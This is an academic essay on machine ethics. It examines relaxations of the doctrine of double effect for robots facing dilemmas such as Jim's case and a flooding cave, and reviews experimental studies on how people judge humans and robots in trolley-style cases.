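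Some critics of autonomous weapons treat the inability to make a sacrifice as a moral defect. They argue that nobody should decide to kill in war without feeling the mental burden of it and putting something of their own at stake, and that machines can do neither. Heller (2023) describes this argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* and challenges it, along with other criticisms that rest on machines not being human. The self-sacrifice clause doesn't depend on the outcome of that debate, because it concerns who bears the harm, whether or not the agent shows courage.

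Consent is a more plausible reason to treat one's own death differently. The woman facing the kidnapper alone has authority over her life, so she may give it up for the hostages, though a stranger may not take it. If consent is the reason, the exception should also cover an adult who freely asks the agent to use his death to save others, but its wording covers only the agent. Consent also applies poorly to a robot, because its designers decided that it should destroy itself.

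### When the victim is someone else

The table applies each version of the doctrine to acts that harm one individual to save several. It assumes that no rule forbids the acts themselves, that the robot's intentions come from its duties (as in the 2017 program), and that the robot's own destruction counts as a harm.

| | 2017 clauses | Kamm's triple effect | 2017 clauses without F4 | Self-sacrifice version |
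|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge: push the man | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Loop: turn the trolley | forbids | permits, if Kamm is right about the goal | permits | forbids |
| Robot stops the trolley with its own body | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |
| Jim's case: shoot a captive | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| Cave: blast the trapped man | permits | depends on the problem of closeness | permits | permits |

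The self-sacrifice version permits nothing new when the victim is another person. In Jim's case, the captive bears the harm, so the exception does not apply and the means clause forbids the shot. If the captain would accept the robot's destruction in place of a captive's death, the robot could sacrifice itself, but it would then no longer be in a super dilemma. The blast in the cave is permissible only because the deletion test already counts the trapped man's death as a side effect.

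Triple effect can help in one kind of super dilemma. If we judge doing nothing by the same standard as an act, Loop is a super dilemma under the strict principle. Turning the trolley fails the means condition, and leaving it alone fails the proportion condition because five people die instead of one. Kamm's doctrine permits the bystander to turn the trolley, but only because turning it removes one threat before the man's body stops another, and Liao's objection to separating the two threats is strong.

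In Jim's case, the robot shoots the captive to make the captain release the others. The shot does not itself remove an earlier threat. The robot aims at the captive, would fire again if it missed, and would not help him dodge, so by Bratman's standards, as Kamm uses them, it intends to kill him. In the cave, the trapped man's death does not contribute to the escape and is not one of the robot's reasons for acting. Triple effect therefore adds nothing to the older question of whether blowing him up is too close to killing him.

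Removing F4 would permit the shot in Jim's case. But it would also permit Foot's judge to hang an innocent man, just as it permits the push in Footbridge, even though the judge and the agent in Footbridge could both refuse and kill nobody.

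## Relaxing the principle when no option passes

A more cautious relaxation than triple effect or the self-sacrifice exception would apply only in a super dilemma, where every option fails the strict principle. Searches of the robot-ethics literature found no published relaxation specifically for super dilemmas, so the proposals below come from moral philosophers, who were mostly thinking of human agents.

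Some roboticists have proposed rules that make no allowance for such cases. *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot perform an action only if there is a proof that it is permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) argues that healthcare robots need a rule against directly causing harm, which would forbid killing one person to save five. The rule is stricter about causing harm than about allowing it, so a robot in Jim's place could obey it by refusing to shoot. The paper would leave ethically complex tasks to trained professionals. This is sensible in a hospital, but no professional can take over from a robot that is alone with the captain and has a minute to decide.

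Hutler and colleagues also defend the Partnership Principle, which says that a person may work with an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe the robot will not violate that person's obligations. They allow for exceptions, such as robots that cannot do serious harm. If they are right, the fact that robots are not people is not enough to justify relaxing the doctrine of double effect for robots. The relaxed version would have to be one that the people using the robot could follow too.

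### Letting a prohibition give way

A robot's list of forbidden acts will probably include killing an innocent person. The act condition makes no exception for emergencies, but threshold deontology would add one. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued in 1989 that such prohibitions hold only until enough is at stake. He thought nobody may torture one innocent person to spare two others from torture, but that saving a whole city would justify the torture.

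A program could let an act pass the act condition if there is no proof that the act is prohibited or if its net benefit reaches a threshold. This threshold would be separate from gamma, the net benefit that every act must exceed, and much higher. Suppose it is 10 lives, and the program counts each death once. Shooting one of Jim's twenty captives has a net benefit of 19, so the shot passes the act condition despite the ban on killing. In the robot version with five prisoners, the net benefit is 4, so the shot fails. Even with twenty captives, the shot would still fail the means condition, so the programmer would have to apply the threshold to that condition as well.

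Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected in 2000 that any such threshold is arbitrary. If ten lives are enough, it is hard to explain why nine are not. Moore had compared this problem to the puzzle about how many stones make a heap. We can know that there are heaps without being sure of the number. That is a fair reply to doubts that any threshold exists, but a programmer cannot leave the number vague.

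Alexander also pointed out that a threshold can make it useful to put more people in danger. With a threshold of 10 and ten captives, the net gain from shooting one is 9, so the robot refuses and all ten die. If a stranger joins the line, the net gain rises to 10, so the robot shoots one person and the other ten survive. A robot that planned ahead could itself drag the stranger into the line, and he would be unharmed if it then shot somebody else. The programmer could forbid the robot to count people it has endangered, but the verdict would still change if the stranger walked over on his own.

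Such a threshold gives the same verdicts as adding a fixed penalty for every killing and then weighing the results. Like any fixed penalty, it cannot replace an absolute ban. Threshold deontologists do not want an absolute ban, but they need to explain why a prohibition that can be overridden to save enough lives is more than a large penalty.

Threshold deontologists usually set the threshold far above 10 lives. If it were 1,000, neither Jim's case nor the cave would come near it, and the robot would still have no acceptable option. Threshold deontology mainly addresses catastrophes, but a super dilemma can arise with just a few people involved.

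### Harming someone who would otherwise fare worse

Kamm proposes an exception to the means condition, which she calls the principle of secondary permissibility. An act that would normally be wrong can become permissible if the agent would otherwise do something permissible that is worse for the same victim. Suppose a robot is permitted to turn a trolley away from five people and onto a side track, killing a man there. It could instead push that man in front of the trolley at a point where the collision would stop the trolley but only break his leg.

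The strict principle permits the robot to kill the man by turning the trolley but forbids it to break his leg by pushing him, because the broken leg would be part of the means of stopping the trolley. That is a bad result for the man, whom the means condition is supposed to protect. Kamm's principle avoids this result by allowing the push, as long as the robot would otherwise turn the trolley. If the robot would otherwise leave the trolley alone, the push doesn't save the man from any harm.

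Secondary permissibility cannot resolve a super dilemma, because it starts from an act that is already permissible and a super dilemma has no such act. Counting the captain's threat as the worse alternative does not help either, because Kamm compares two things that the agent itself might do to the victim, and here the soldiers kill the captive if the robot refuses to shoot.

A different argument for loosening the means condition depends only on what will happen to the victim. In Jim's case, it runs as follows:

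1. If the robot refuses, the soldiers will kill the captive along with everyone else.
2. If the robot shoots him, he dies in the same way at about the same time.
3. The shot therefore leaves him no worse off than a refusal would.
4. The shot saves the other nineteen.
5. An act that benefits some people and leaves nobody worse off is permissible, even if it uses someone as a means.
6. The robot may therefore shoot him.

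The fifth step is the doubtful one. In McMahan's example, a man who is about to be murdered is no worse off if you shoot him first for his organs, yet most people think you may not. But you could have saved that man if you had accepted some broken bones, so he will die anyway only because you choose not to save him, whereas a robot in Jim's place cannot save all twenty captives even by sacrificing itself. McMahan's example shows that the fifth step is not true in general, but a narrower version, limited to victims the agent cannot save, might still be true.

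In the gun study, Bringsjord and colleagues based the wrongness of killing on the victim's lost chance of reaching his goals. That would support the narrower version, because a captive the soldiers are about to shoot has almost no such chance left. But by that account, there is also little wrong with killing a hospital patient who has ten minutes to live, which most people would call murder. A right not to be killed explains the patient's case better, and the captive has that right too.

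A captive might waive the principle's protection. Suppose the robot promises to draw lots. Each captive then has a 19 in 20 chance of survival if the robot accepts the offer and no chance if it refuses, so all of them have a reason to beg it to accept, as they do in Williams's story. Nallur and colleagues describe a proposal by Nallur that a machine settle conflicts between principles by using the one that the people immediately affected prefer. That would favour shooting here. The man in the cave has no such reason to agree to the blast, because he dies either way and the blast only kills him sooner. If he consents, he does so for the people behind him.

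### What remains without the intention condition

Removing the intention condition alone changes fairly little if the means condition stays. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* describes rules by Berreby and colleagues that contain no separate rule about intention. They still exclude the push in Footbridge, because a bad effect leads to the good one, but they would not exclude a harm that a machine wants for its own sake. For example, if a robot turns a trolley because it wants the man on the spur dead, its act passes if five other people happen to survive as a result.

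Removing both conditions leaves only the list of forbidden acts and the weighing of good against bad. The list cannot replace the missing conditions. If it forbids killing the innocent, it forbids both turning the trolley in Switch and pushing the heavy man in Footbridge. If it forbids neither act, the proportion condition permits both. A programmer could separate the cases by forbidding pushes, but the robot would still be allowed to kill the heavy man by opening a trapdoor under him.

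Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that the doctrine differs from simple consequentialist theories, such as act utilitarianism, because it treats intentions as crucial in themselves. Under act utilitarianism, an act is obligatory if it produces more utility than any alternative. Without the intention and means conditions, double effect would in one way be laxer than utilitarianism. If a robot can turn a trolley onto a spur with one person or a spur with two, utilitarianism requires it to choose the spur with one, but the proportion condition can permit either.

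### A two-stage rule

A programmer who wants to loosen the principle only in super dilemmas could write a conditional rule. The following procedure illustrates how it might work and is not a published proposal:

1. List every option, including doing nothing.
2. Test each option against the strict principle. Doing nothing passes if the robot does not aim at the harm and every way of preventing the harm would injure someone who is otherwise safe.
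3. If any option passes, choose among the options that pass and stop.
4. If none passes, test the options again with a looser version of the act, intention and means conditions. The proportion condition still applies.
5. If any option passes the looser test, choose the one that does the least harm. Otherwise do nothing and report that no option passed.

How the rule behaves depends largely on how step 2 treats doing nothing. If doing nothing always passed, the robot would never apply the looser test. If doing nothing had to meet all four conditions, the robot would also apply the looser test in Footbridge and the judge's case. Under step 2 as written, doing nothing passes in Footbridge because the only way to save the five would kill a man who is otherwise safe. The robot therefore does nothing, however many people are on the track. Threshold deontology would permit the push once enough lives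 were at stake, so the two-stage rule is stricter in this respect.

The looser test applies to both Jim's case and the cave. The captive and the trapped man are not otherwise safe, so doing nothing fails step 2. The shot also fails the strict test, as does the blast if we count blowing the man up as killing him. Both acts save enough lives to pass the proportion condition, so the outcome depends on the looser test. The table compares five tests and includes the five-prisoner version of Jim's case.

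| Looser test | Jim, 20 captives (gain 19) | Jim, 5 prisoners (gain 4) | Cave (gain 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The net gain is at least 10 lives | permits the shot | forbids the shot | forbids the blast |
| The victim is no worse off than if the robot did nothing | permits the shot | permits the shot | permits the blast, unless a few minutes of life count |
| The victim would die whatever else the robot did | forbids the shot | forbids the shot | permits the blast |
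| Secondary permissibility | forbids the shot | forbids the shot | forbids the blast |
| The proportion condition is enough | permits the shot | permits the shot | permits the blast |

The second and third tests both check whether the victim will die anyway, but they give different results in Jim's case. Each captive will die if the robot refuses, but would live if the robot shot somebody else. The captive it picks can therefore ask why it picked him. Drawing lots would answer this complaint, but it still would not be true that he dies whatever else the robot does. The man in the cave has no such complaint, because no one else's death would clear the exit.

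The proportion-only test gives the same verdicts here as the comparison with doing nothing, but the two can differ when there is another possible victim. Suppose the captain will also release all twenty captives if the robot shoots a woman walking past. Either way, one person dies instead of twenty, so the proportion-only test allows the robot to shoot her. The comparison with doing nothing forbids it because she would be unharmed if the robot did nothing. If programmers want any version of the two-stage rule, this comparison is the best of the five tests because it lets the robot save the captives without letting it harm people who were not already in danger.

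Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing approaches to programming ethics interpret moral requirements too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. The two-stage rule addresses excessive strictness, but its results can be hard to predict because a small change in the options can switch the robot from one test to the other. For example, if the robot discovers that it can fake the shooting, the faked shooting passes the strict test and a real one is again forbidden.

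### A captor who knows the rule

The captain in Jim's case set up the dilemma himself. If he knows that the robot follows the strict principle, he gains nothing by offering it the choice, because it will not shoot. But anyone who can threaten enough people can get a robot with the two-stage rule to kill someone. The captain might want such a killing for propaganda, or to make the robot's owners share the blame. Under a threshold test, he also has a reason to seize more hostages until there are enough to meet the threshold.

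How much this matters depends on how often captors would make threats because of the rule. If a captor would have threatened twenty people anyway, the looser rule saves 19 lives. It leads to one death each time a captor makes the threat only because the robot will shoot. The looser rule therefore causes more deaths than it prevents if it encourages more than 19 such threats for every threat that would have happened anyway. Nobody has data on this rate, and it would probably vary with where people use the robots.

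Protecting the robot's software does not solve the problem. Bringsjord and Giancola recommend an "ethical substrate", a layer of the operating system that checks every higher-level program's commands to the robot. They warn that a harmful plan may go through if someone strips out ethical controls placed higher up. But the captain does not need to remove any controls, because he arranges a situation in which they permit the shot.

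The best reply is to exclude threats from the two-stage rule, so that the looser test applies only when the danger does not come from someone trying to influence the robot. The exclusion is not arbitrary, because captors, unlike rising water, respond to the robot's policy. It would still permit the blast in the cave but forbid the shot in Jim's case, so whenever the threat is real, nineteen people who could have been saved would die. An attacker could also evade the exclusion by blocking a cave's exit and making the flood look like an accident.

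### A robot that overlooks an option

A robot can also wrongly conclude that it is in a super dilemma. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* points out that even a perfect ethical reasoner can produce unethical behaviour if the robot misperceives the situation and gives the reasoner incorrect inputs. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes a rescue robot in a disaster zone that sees a citizen performing an emergency tracheostomy, cutting an opening in the victim's windpipe so that he can breathe. If the robot takes Asimov's First Law literally, it may treat the cut as an injury it has to prevent, and stop the operation.

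The list of options may also be incomplete. *Accounting for Context* notes that an obligation may depend on the limited set of actions someone considered, and recommends lowering confidence in the obligation when another action turns up. Omissions are especially dangerous under a two-stage rule. If the designers of the robot in the cave forgot that it can widen the exit with a drill, the strict test rejects everything on the list and the looser test permits the blast. Under the strict principle alone, the same omission would leave the robot waiting. That would also be disastrous, but the robot would not have killed anyone.

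A slow computer could have the same effect as a missing option. The 2017 program needs proofs for its proportion and means clauses, so if time runs out before it finds them, an acceptable option looks the same as one that fails. The less time the robot has to compute, the more often it would classify every option as failing and switch to the looser test. A programmer can prevent this by recording "unknown" separately from "fails" and allowing the looser test only when every option has definitely failed. This is safer, but the robot may then be unable to use the looser test in the emergencies it was designed for.

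Uncertainty about the threat itself needs a separate safeguard. Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability $p$ that the captain will carry out his threat, and is sure that he will keep his promise if it shoots. If it refuses, the expected number of deaths is $20p$. If it shoots, one person dies. With a gamma of 2, the shot passes the proportion condition when

$$20p-1>2$$

so the robot shoots whenever $p$ is above 0.15. Even if it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the captain is bluffing, the expected net gain is 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3, which is enough. Few people who think that Jim should shoot would accept this, because they imagine him knowing that the threat is real. The rule would need a separate requirement that the robot be nearly certain of the danger and of the absence of alternatives, however many lives are at stake.

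Designers can reduce these errors in several ways. The hospital study by Bringsjord and colleagues showed how a supervising program could resolve conflicting reports before making an ethical decision. In the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Dennis recommends model checking, which explores every path through a formal model of a scenario before people use the robot. This can reveal a missing option if the model includes it, but the model will also lack any fact that nobody thought of.

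The robot could also consult a person before applying the looser test. In a demonstration for *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), the robot's moral rules forbade it to destroy any object. When the only possible readings of an order were requests to destroy one of two notebooks, the robot explained why it could not destroy either and waited for further instructions. A similar pause would give people a chance to notice that the captain is bluffing or that the robot has a drill. It would work well in a flooding cave with a radio link and an hour to spare, but not in Jim's case, because the captain could shoot everyone before a reply arrived.

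### Whether a prohibition survives its exceptions

Elizabeth Anscombe thought it wrong even to consider such exceptions. In 1958 she wrote that anyone who thinks in advance that it is an open question whether to have an innocent man judicially executed shows a corrupt mind, and that she did not want to argue with him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later denied that double effect permits a bystander even to turn the trolley in Switch. On her view, a prohibition on killing the innocent must exclude some options before the agent weighs anything. A robot with the two-stage rule tests for an exception every time it finds no acceptable option, so killing an innocent person is never fully excluded.

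Traditional Catholic writers would also reject the rule because it treats the conditions as separable. An article in Health Care Ethics USA describes the four conditions as integral parts of a whole, all of which an agent must satisfy. Some critics of the doctrine agree that its conditions cannot have exceptions. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* argues that if intending a bad effect is not always wrong, we should reject the doctrine. If both sides are right, a relaxed version of the doctrine is no longer double effect.

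A defender of the relaxation can reply that under a comparative version of the doctrine, such as Quinn's, it is reasonable to ask whether saving nineteen people is enough to justify direct harm to a victim who would die anyway. The two-stage rule is also closer to an absolute ban than threshold deontology is, because it forbids the push in Footbridge no matter how many lives the push would save. It makes an exception only when refusing would not keep the victim alive.

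This reply would not persuade Anscombe, but her view doesn't require the relaxation. If killing the innocent is always wrong and doing nothing is always possible, the robot in Jim's place has an acceptable option, which is to refuse. The disagreement is therefore about whether refusing is acceptable when it protects nobody, and the wording of the two-stage rule cannot settle that.

Nallur raises the more practical worry that a machine that can ignore one way of reasoning can ignore all of them. He accepts this so that machines can decide more like people, and suggests using it to judge how much autonomy to grant them. A robot with the two-stage rule has much less freedom, because it can set aside a condition only after a fixed test. But its software must still be able to choose an innocent person and plan how to kill him, an ability that a robot following the strict principle doesn't need.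 A fault in the test could activate that ability in an ordinary case.

### What is still owed after the least bad act

A person who does the least bad thing may still do something wrong. Williams argued in a 1965 paper that when someone acts for the best in a conflict of duties, the duty he fails to carry out does not disappear. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would naturally feel regret even if he thought he had acted for the best, and Williams did not think this regret was irrational. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

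Relaxing the principle appears to deny that there is any moral remainder. If the looser test classifies the shot as permissible, the robot's records will say it did nothing wrong, just as if it had turned the trolley in Switch. An investigator relying on those records would have no reason to look further, and the dead man's family could expect no apology or compensation. The robot presumably cannot feel regret, so any remainder would have to appear in what its designers and owners do afterwards.

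The ranking of acts in Bringsjord and Giancola's slides does not solve this problem. Its seven categories range from deviltry through forbidden, neutral and obligatory acts to heroic ones, but none covers an act that wrongs someone even though the agent has good reason to choose it. The robot has no basis for choosing the shot if we classify it as forbidden, and classifying it as neutral would mean that nobody owes the captive's family anything.

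A programmer can avoid this by separating the question of what is permissible from the question of what the robot does when nothing is. The strict principle would stay unchanged, so the shot would still violate it. Under a further rule, the robot would choose the least bad violation and record it as a violation, and people would have to investigate and make amends. The logic stays consistent as long as the program does not treat "chosen" as "permitted" or "obligatory". This arrangement fits Williams's view that Jim probably should shoot, but that this does not mean he wrongs nobody. Anscombe would still object that the robot kills an innocent man, however the program labels the act.

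## What people judge permissible for humans and for robots

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose double effect for robots partly because people already seem to judge by it. Someone who wants to relax the doctrine could also appeal to public opinion, since some experiments suggest people expect a robot to sacrifice one person to save several. The evidence for both claims is weaker than short summaries of the experiments suggest.

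### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website. Each visitor read several short stories and judged whether a character's action in each was morally permissible. The researchers compared only each person's first answer, so that earlier stories could not affect the results.

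Two of the stories were versions of Switch and Footbridge, with Denise turning a runaway train and Frank pushing a heavy man off a bridge. These cases differ in several ways. Frank uses the man's body, but he also touches him and creates a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore added a pair in which both agents throw a switch. Ned's switch sends the train into a man whose body stops it, as in Loop. Oscar's switch also leads to a man's death, but only as a side effect.

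| | Role of the man's death | People who called the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train | side effect | 89% |
| Oscar throws a switch | side effect | 72% |
| Ned throws a switch | means | 56% |
| Frank pushes the man | means | 11% |

The 16-point gap between Oscar and Ned is good evidence that some people care whether a death is a means. But most people permitted what Ned did, which the strict principle forbids. If everyone who accepts Ned's act also accepts Oscar's, then 56 per cent would permit both acts, 28 per cent would forbid both, and only 16 per cent would follow the doctrine by permitting Oscar's and forbidding Ned's. Ned and Frank both use a man as a means, yet the gap between them is 45 points, so most of the difference between Switch and Footbridge probably comes from something other than the means condition.

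All 36 groups large enough to test, including groups defined by religion, age, education and nationality, judged Denise's act more acceptable than Frank's. All 16 groups large enough for the other comparison judged Oscar's act more acceptable than Ned's. The sample was mostly American, but Awad et al. (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a similar pattern among 70,000 people. People in every country ranked three sacrificial dilemmas in the same order, although the share who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably.

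Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated the possible influences more carefully. They asked 332 people to rate acts and omissions on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. The stories formed 18 pairs, and the two stories in a pair differed in only one respect. For example, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Compared with Evan:

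- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. People rated this 0.50 points more permissible.
- Jeff declines to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling. People rated this 0.70 points more permissible.
- Frank pushes the man by hand. People rated this 1.07 points less permissible.

Each kind of comparison had six pairs. On average, using a death as a means lowered the rating by 0.46 points compared with causing it as a side effect, and touching the victim lowered it by 0.47. Causing a death by acting instead of by failing to act lowered it by 0.89. The means condition therefore reflects a distinction that affects people's judgments, but none of the four conditions mentions the difference between acting and failing to act, which had the largest effect. Many people would presumably reject a test for robots that judged doing nothing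 by the same standard as acting.

### Judging by a principle without being able to state it

Cushman and colleagues also asked people to explain why they had judged two stories differently. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could account for the answers. By that generous standard, 81 per cent of explanations were sufficient when the stories contrasted acts with omissions, 60 per cent when they contrasted touching with not touching, and 32 per cent when they contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect. For this last contrast, people said they were unsure how to justify their answers in 22 per cent of cases, and denied that the two stories differed morally in 17 per cent.

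Hauser and colleagues found much the same for Denise and Frank. After they excluded blank answers and those that added facts to the story, 30 per cent of the explanations were sufficient. Even among people with some knowledge of moral philosophy, the figure was only 41 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for everyone else.

Explanations for Ned and Oscar were harder to collect because only 5.8 per cent of people who saw both stories in one session judged them differently. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and asked them about the other, on average about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 judged Oscar's act permissible but not Ned's. Only 23 of their explanations were clear enough to use, and three of those were sufficient.

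Hauser and colleagues suggest that people gave the same answer to both stories in one session because the stories looked so similar. Another possibility is that most people, once they see exactly how the stories differ, decide that the difference doesn't matter. That would weaken the argument that robots should follow double effect because the public endorses it. If a robot cited the means condition to explain its refusal, people who agreed with the refusal would often not recognise that reason as their own.

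The cause of the pattern is also uncertain. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects affects how people understand events even when nothing moral is at stake, and that this seems to explain why it affects their moral judgments. A critic of double effect could conclude that people have no principle about using others, only a general tendency to see some results as more closely tied to an agent. A defender can reply that anyone who cares about intentions has to work out what someone intended before judging him, so moral judgment should depend on a nonmoral understanding of plans.

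### A repairman and a robot in the mine

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) made the first comparison of how people judge humans and robots in such a dilemma. They ran two online experiments with 316 people, using a version of the trolley case set in a coal mine. Four miners are in a train with no brakes that is about to crash into a wall. For some participants, a human repairman at a control switch can send the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. For others, an advanced repair robot is at the switch.

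The results suggested that people expect robots to make the sacrifice more than they expect humans to. But Scheutz and Malle later acknowledged in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives* that the story did not make clear whether the single miner's death was a means of saving the others. They rewrote the story to say that hitting the miner would slow the train, and tested the new version on 199 people. The table shows how people judged the first agent they read about.

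| | 2015: human | 2015: robot | Means version: human | Means version: robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting was wrong | 49% | 13% | 39% | 33% |
| Not acting was wrong | 15% | 30% | 14% | 18% |
| Blame for acting, out of 100 | 60 | 40 | 42 for both agents combined | 42 for both agents combined |
| Blame for not acting, out of 100 | 12 | 29 | 22 for both agents combined | 22 for both agents combined |

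In the 2015 research, more people judged it wrong for the human to act than to do nothing, while more judged it wrong for the robot to do nothing than to act. People also blamed the robot much more than the human for failing to act, but they still blamed the robot more for acting than for not acting. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About* reports three more studies to support the claim that people blame robots more for inaction than for action. That claim goes further than the 2015 blame ratings support, though it fits the judgments of wrongness.

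In the means version, the difference between the human and the robot was not statistically significant. If that result is right, people would be more lenient towards robots when a death is a side effect, which the strict principle can already permit. But they would hold robots to the same standard as humans when a death is used as a means, which is where relaxing the principle would change a robot's behaviour.

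There are three reasons not to rely on this result yet. Only about 50 people judged each combination of agent and decision, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen points. The new wording also emphasised that the four miners could be saved, which may have made the sacrifice more attractive. Finally, a smaller share of people condemned the human for acting than in 2015, although double effect predicts a rise when the death is clearly a means.

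The order of the questions also affected the answers. When people judged the robot first, 33 per cent thought it was wrong for the robot to act, compared with 24 per cent of those who had just judged the human. When people judged the human first, 14 per cent condemned him for doing nothing, compared with 35 per cent of those who had just judged the robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people use their judgement of the first agent as a standard for the second. Changing the order of a survey's questions could make the public look more or less willing to let robots kill.

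In the means version, 64 per cent of people overall thought it was not wrong to act, and 84 per cent thought it was not wrong to refrain. Different people answered the two questions, but if the groups were alike, at least 48 per cent would think neither choice wrong. These people would consider it permissible, but not compulsory, to sacrifice a man as a means to the better outcome.

### Later comparisons

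The 2015 result has held up in some studies and not in others. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports two experiments comparing people in the United States and Japan, which found parallel patterns of blame for robots. But according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, another study by Komatsu found that people's judgments of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was human or a robot, or on whether it acted. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the wider evidence on blaming artificial agents as mixed and apparently very dependent on context.

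*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which launching a drone strike would stop a terrorist attack but put a child's life at risk. People held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. In the mine dilemma, people had judged the human more harshly for acting. Context can matter a lot, so it is unsafe to generalize that people want humans to hold back and robots to intervene.

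People do not always want robots to save the greater number either. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably when it saved one innocent victim than when it saved two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes a version in which the two were drunk, and people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. Both rescues would satisfy double effect, since the robot harms nobody and does not use anyone's death as a means. People seem to want robots to consider who is at fault, which is not part of any of the doctrine's four conditions.

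None of these cases closely resembles Jim's or the cave, because the miner on the side rail and the man on the footbridge are both safe unless somebody sacrifices them. Some of Hauser and colleagues' participants explained their answers by saying that a death was "inevitable" in one trolley case but not in the other. The researchers counted this explanation as insufficient unless people elaborated. These answers suggest that people may find inevitability important, but they don't show how much people would let it excuse.

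An experiment on this question would need to keep the act and the number of deaths the same and change only whether the victim would survive if the robot refused to act. It would also have to distinguish a victim who will die if the robot does nothing from one who will die whatever else the robot does, because two of the looser tests treat these cases differently.

### Whether dilemmas can test a machine

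Even a large, careful survey measures only what people think. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that machine ethics researchers often mistake this for a measure of what is right. His main example is the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that collected nearly 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. One of its designers said its purpose was to describe people's preferences, but he and two of his co-authors soon helped write a proposal to automate such decisions by aggregating people's votes.

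A benchmark is a dataset and a way to score a program against it. LaCroix points out that if the data are survey answers, a high score shows that the program agrees with the average respondent. Philosophers instead use dilemmas by changing the details of a case until people's intuitions change, then looking for a theory that explains why. In LaCroix's view, a dilemma has no right answer by design, so scoring a machine against one is a category mistake. He worries that a manufacturer could call its car ethical because it does well on a set of trolley problems.

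His argument also applies to machines in super dilemmas. An engineer might tell a robot to choose the least unethical option when none is ethical. LaCroix objects that this assumes we already know how to rank the options, which moral philosophers disagree about.

Researchers who use dilemmas have defended the practice. *Embedded ethics* argues that dilemmas are a legitimate starting point for designing automated ethical judgment because people have long used them to reason about ethics. Others recommend only certain kinds of dilemma as benchmarks. Someone who thinks there are no objective moral facts can go further and say that social acceptability is the closest thing to ethics that anyone could measure. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but replies that researchers often present their results as if they had measured more than social acceptability.

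That criticism is fair, but LaCroix's claim that dilemmas have no right answers is too strong. A defender of double effect has a reason to think that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong. LaCroix allows that dilemmas could validate a machine if we had established which moral theory was correct. Without settling that question, designers who have chosen double effect can still run a program on Switch and Footbridge to see whether it applies the doctrine properly. A wrong verdict would reveal a fault in the program, but the test can't show whether they were right to choose the doctrine.

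### Whether to trust intuitions about trolleys

LaCroix objects to using intuitions as an answer key, but Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, doubts that intuitions about particular trolley cases are reliable at all. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, because the following claims all seem plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Sacrificing one person to save several is permissible in Switch.
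2. It is impermissible in Footbridge.
3. The two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way.
4. If two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way, the same verdict applies to both.

Supporters of double effect reject the third claim, whereas Königs keeps it and dismisses the intuitions behind the first two. Philosophers have tried for decades to find a plausible principle that fits people's judgments about trolley cases, but counterexamples have defeated each attempt. Königs relies especially on a finding by the psychologist Joshua Greene that most people judge it permissible to drop the heavy man onto the track through a trapdoor but not to push him. Double effect treats these acts alike, and it is hard to imagine a moral difference between them.

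Königs concludes that designers of self-driving cars should rely on more general judgments, for example that killing more people is worse than killing fewer, or that drivers should not shift risks onto cyclists and pedestrians. He would give little weight to the Moral Machine results.

Kamm and others are more optimistic about learning from cases, though Kamm agrees that a principle must express a plausible value as well as fit our intuitions. Geoff Keeling argues that a principle justified in this way would probably apply to self-driving cars too. Hauser and colleagues also defend artificial cases as a research method, because people have no personal attachment to the details and researchers can change one feature at a time.

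Their point about changing one feature at a time partly answers Königs. The trapdoor result shows that touching the victim affects people's judgments, but it does not rule out a separate effect of using him as a means. Cushman and colleagues found such an effect even when the agent pulled a lever in both stories. People who cited physical contact were often reluctant to say that it mattered morally, so a defender of double effect can treat contact as a distortion and keep the means condition. But to decide which influence is the distortion, the defender has to judge which one matters in principle, which is the kind of general judgment Königs recommends.

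Another objection to Königs is that trolley cases mislead people because they are too simple, so intuitions about realistic crashes might be more reliable. He replies that nobody has shown that simplicity is what misleads people, and that researchers would probably simplify the crashes too. Realistic cases also add uncertainty and other people's reactions, which people usually handle badly.

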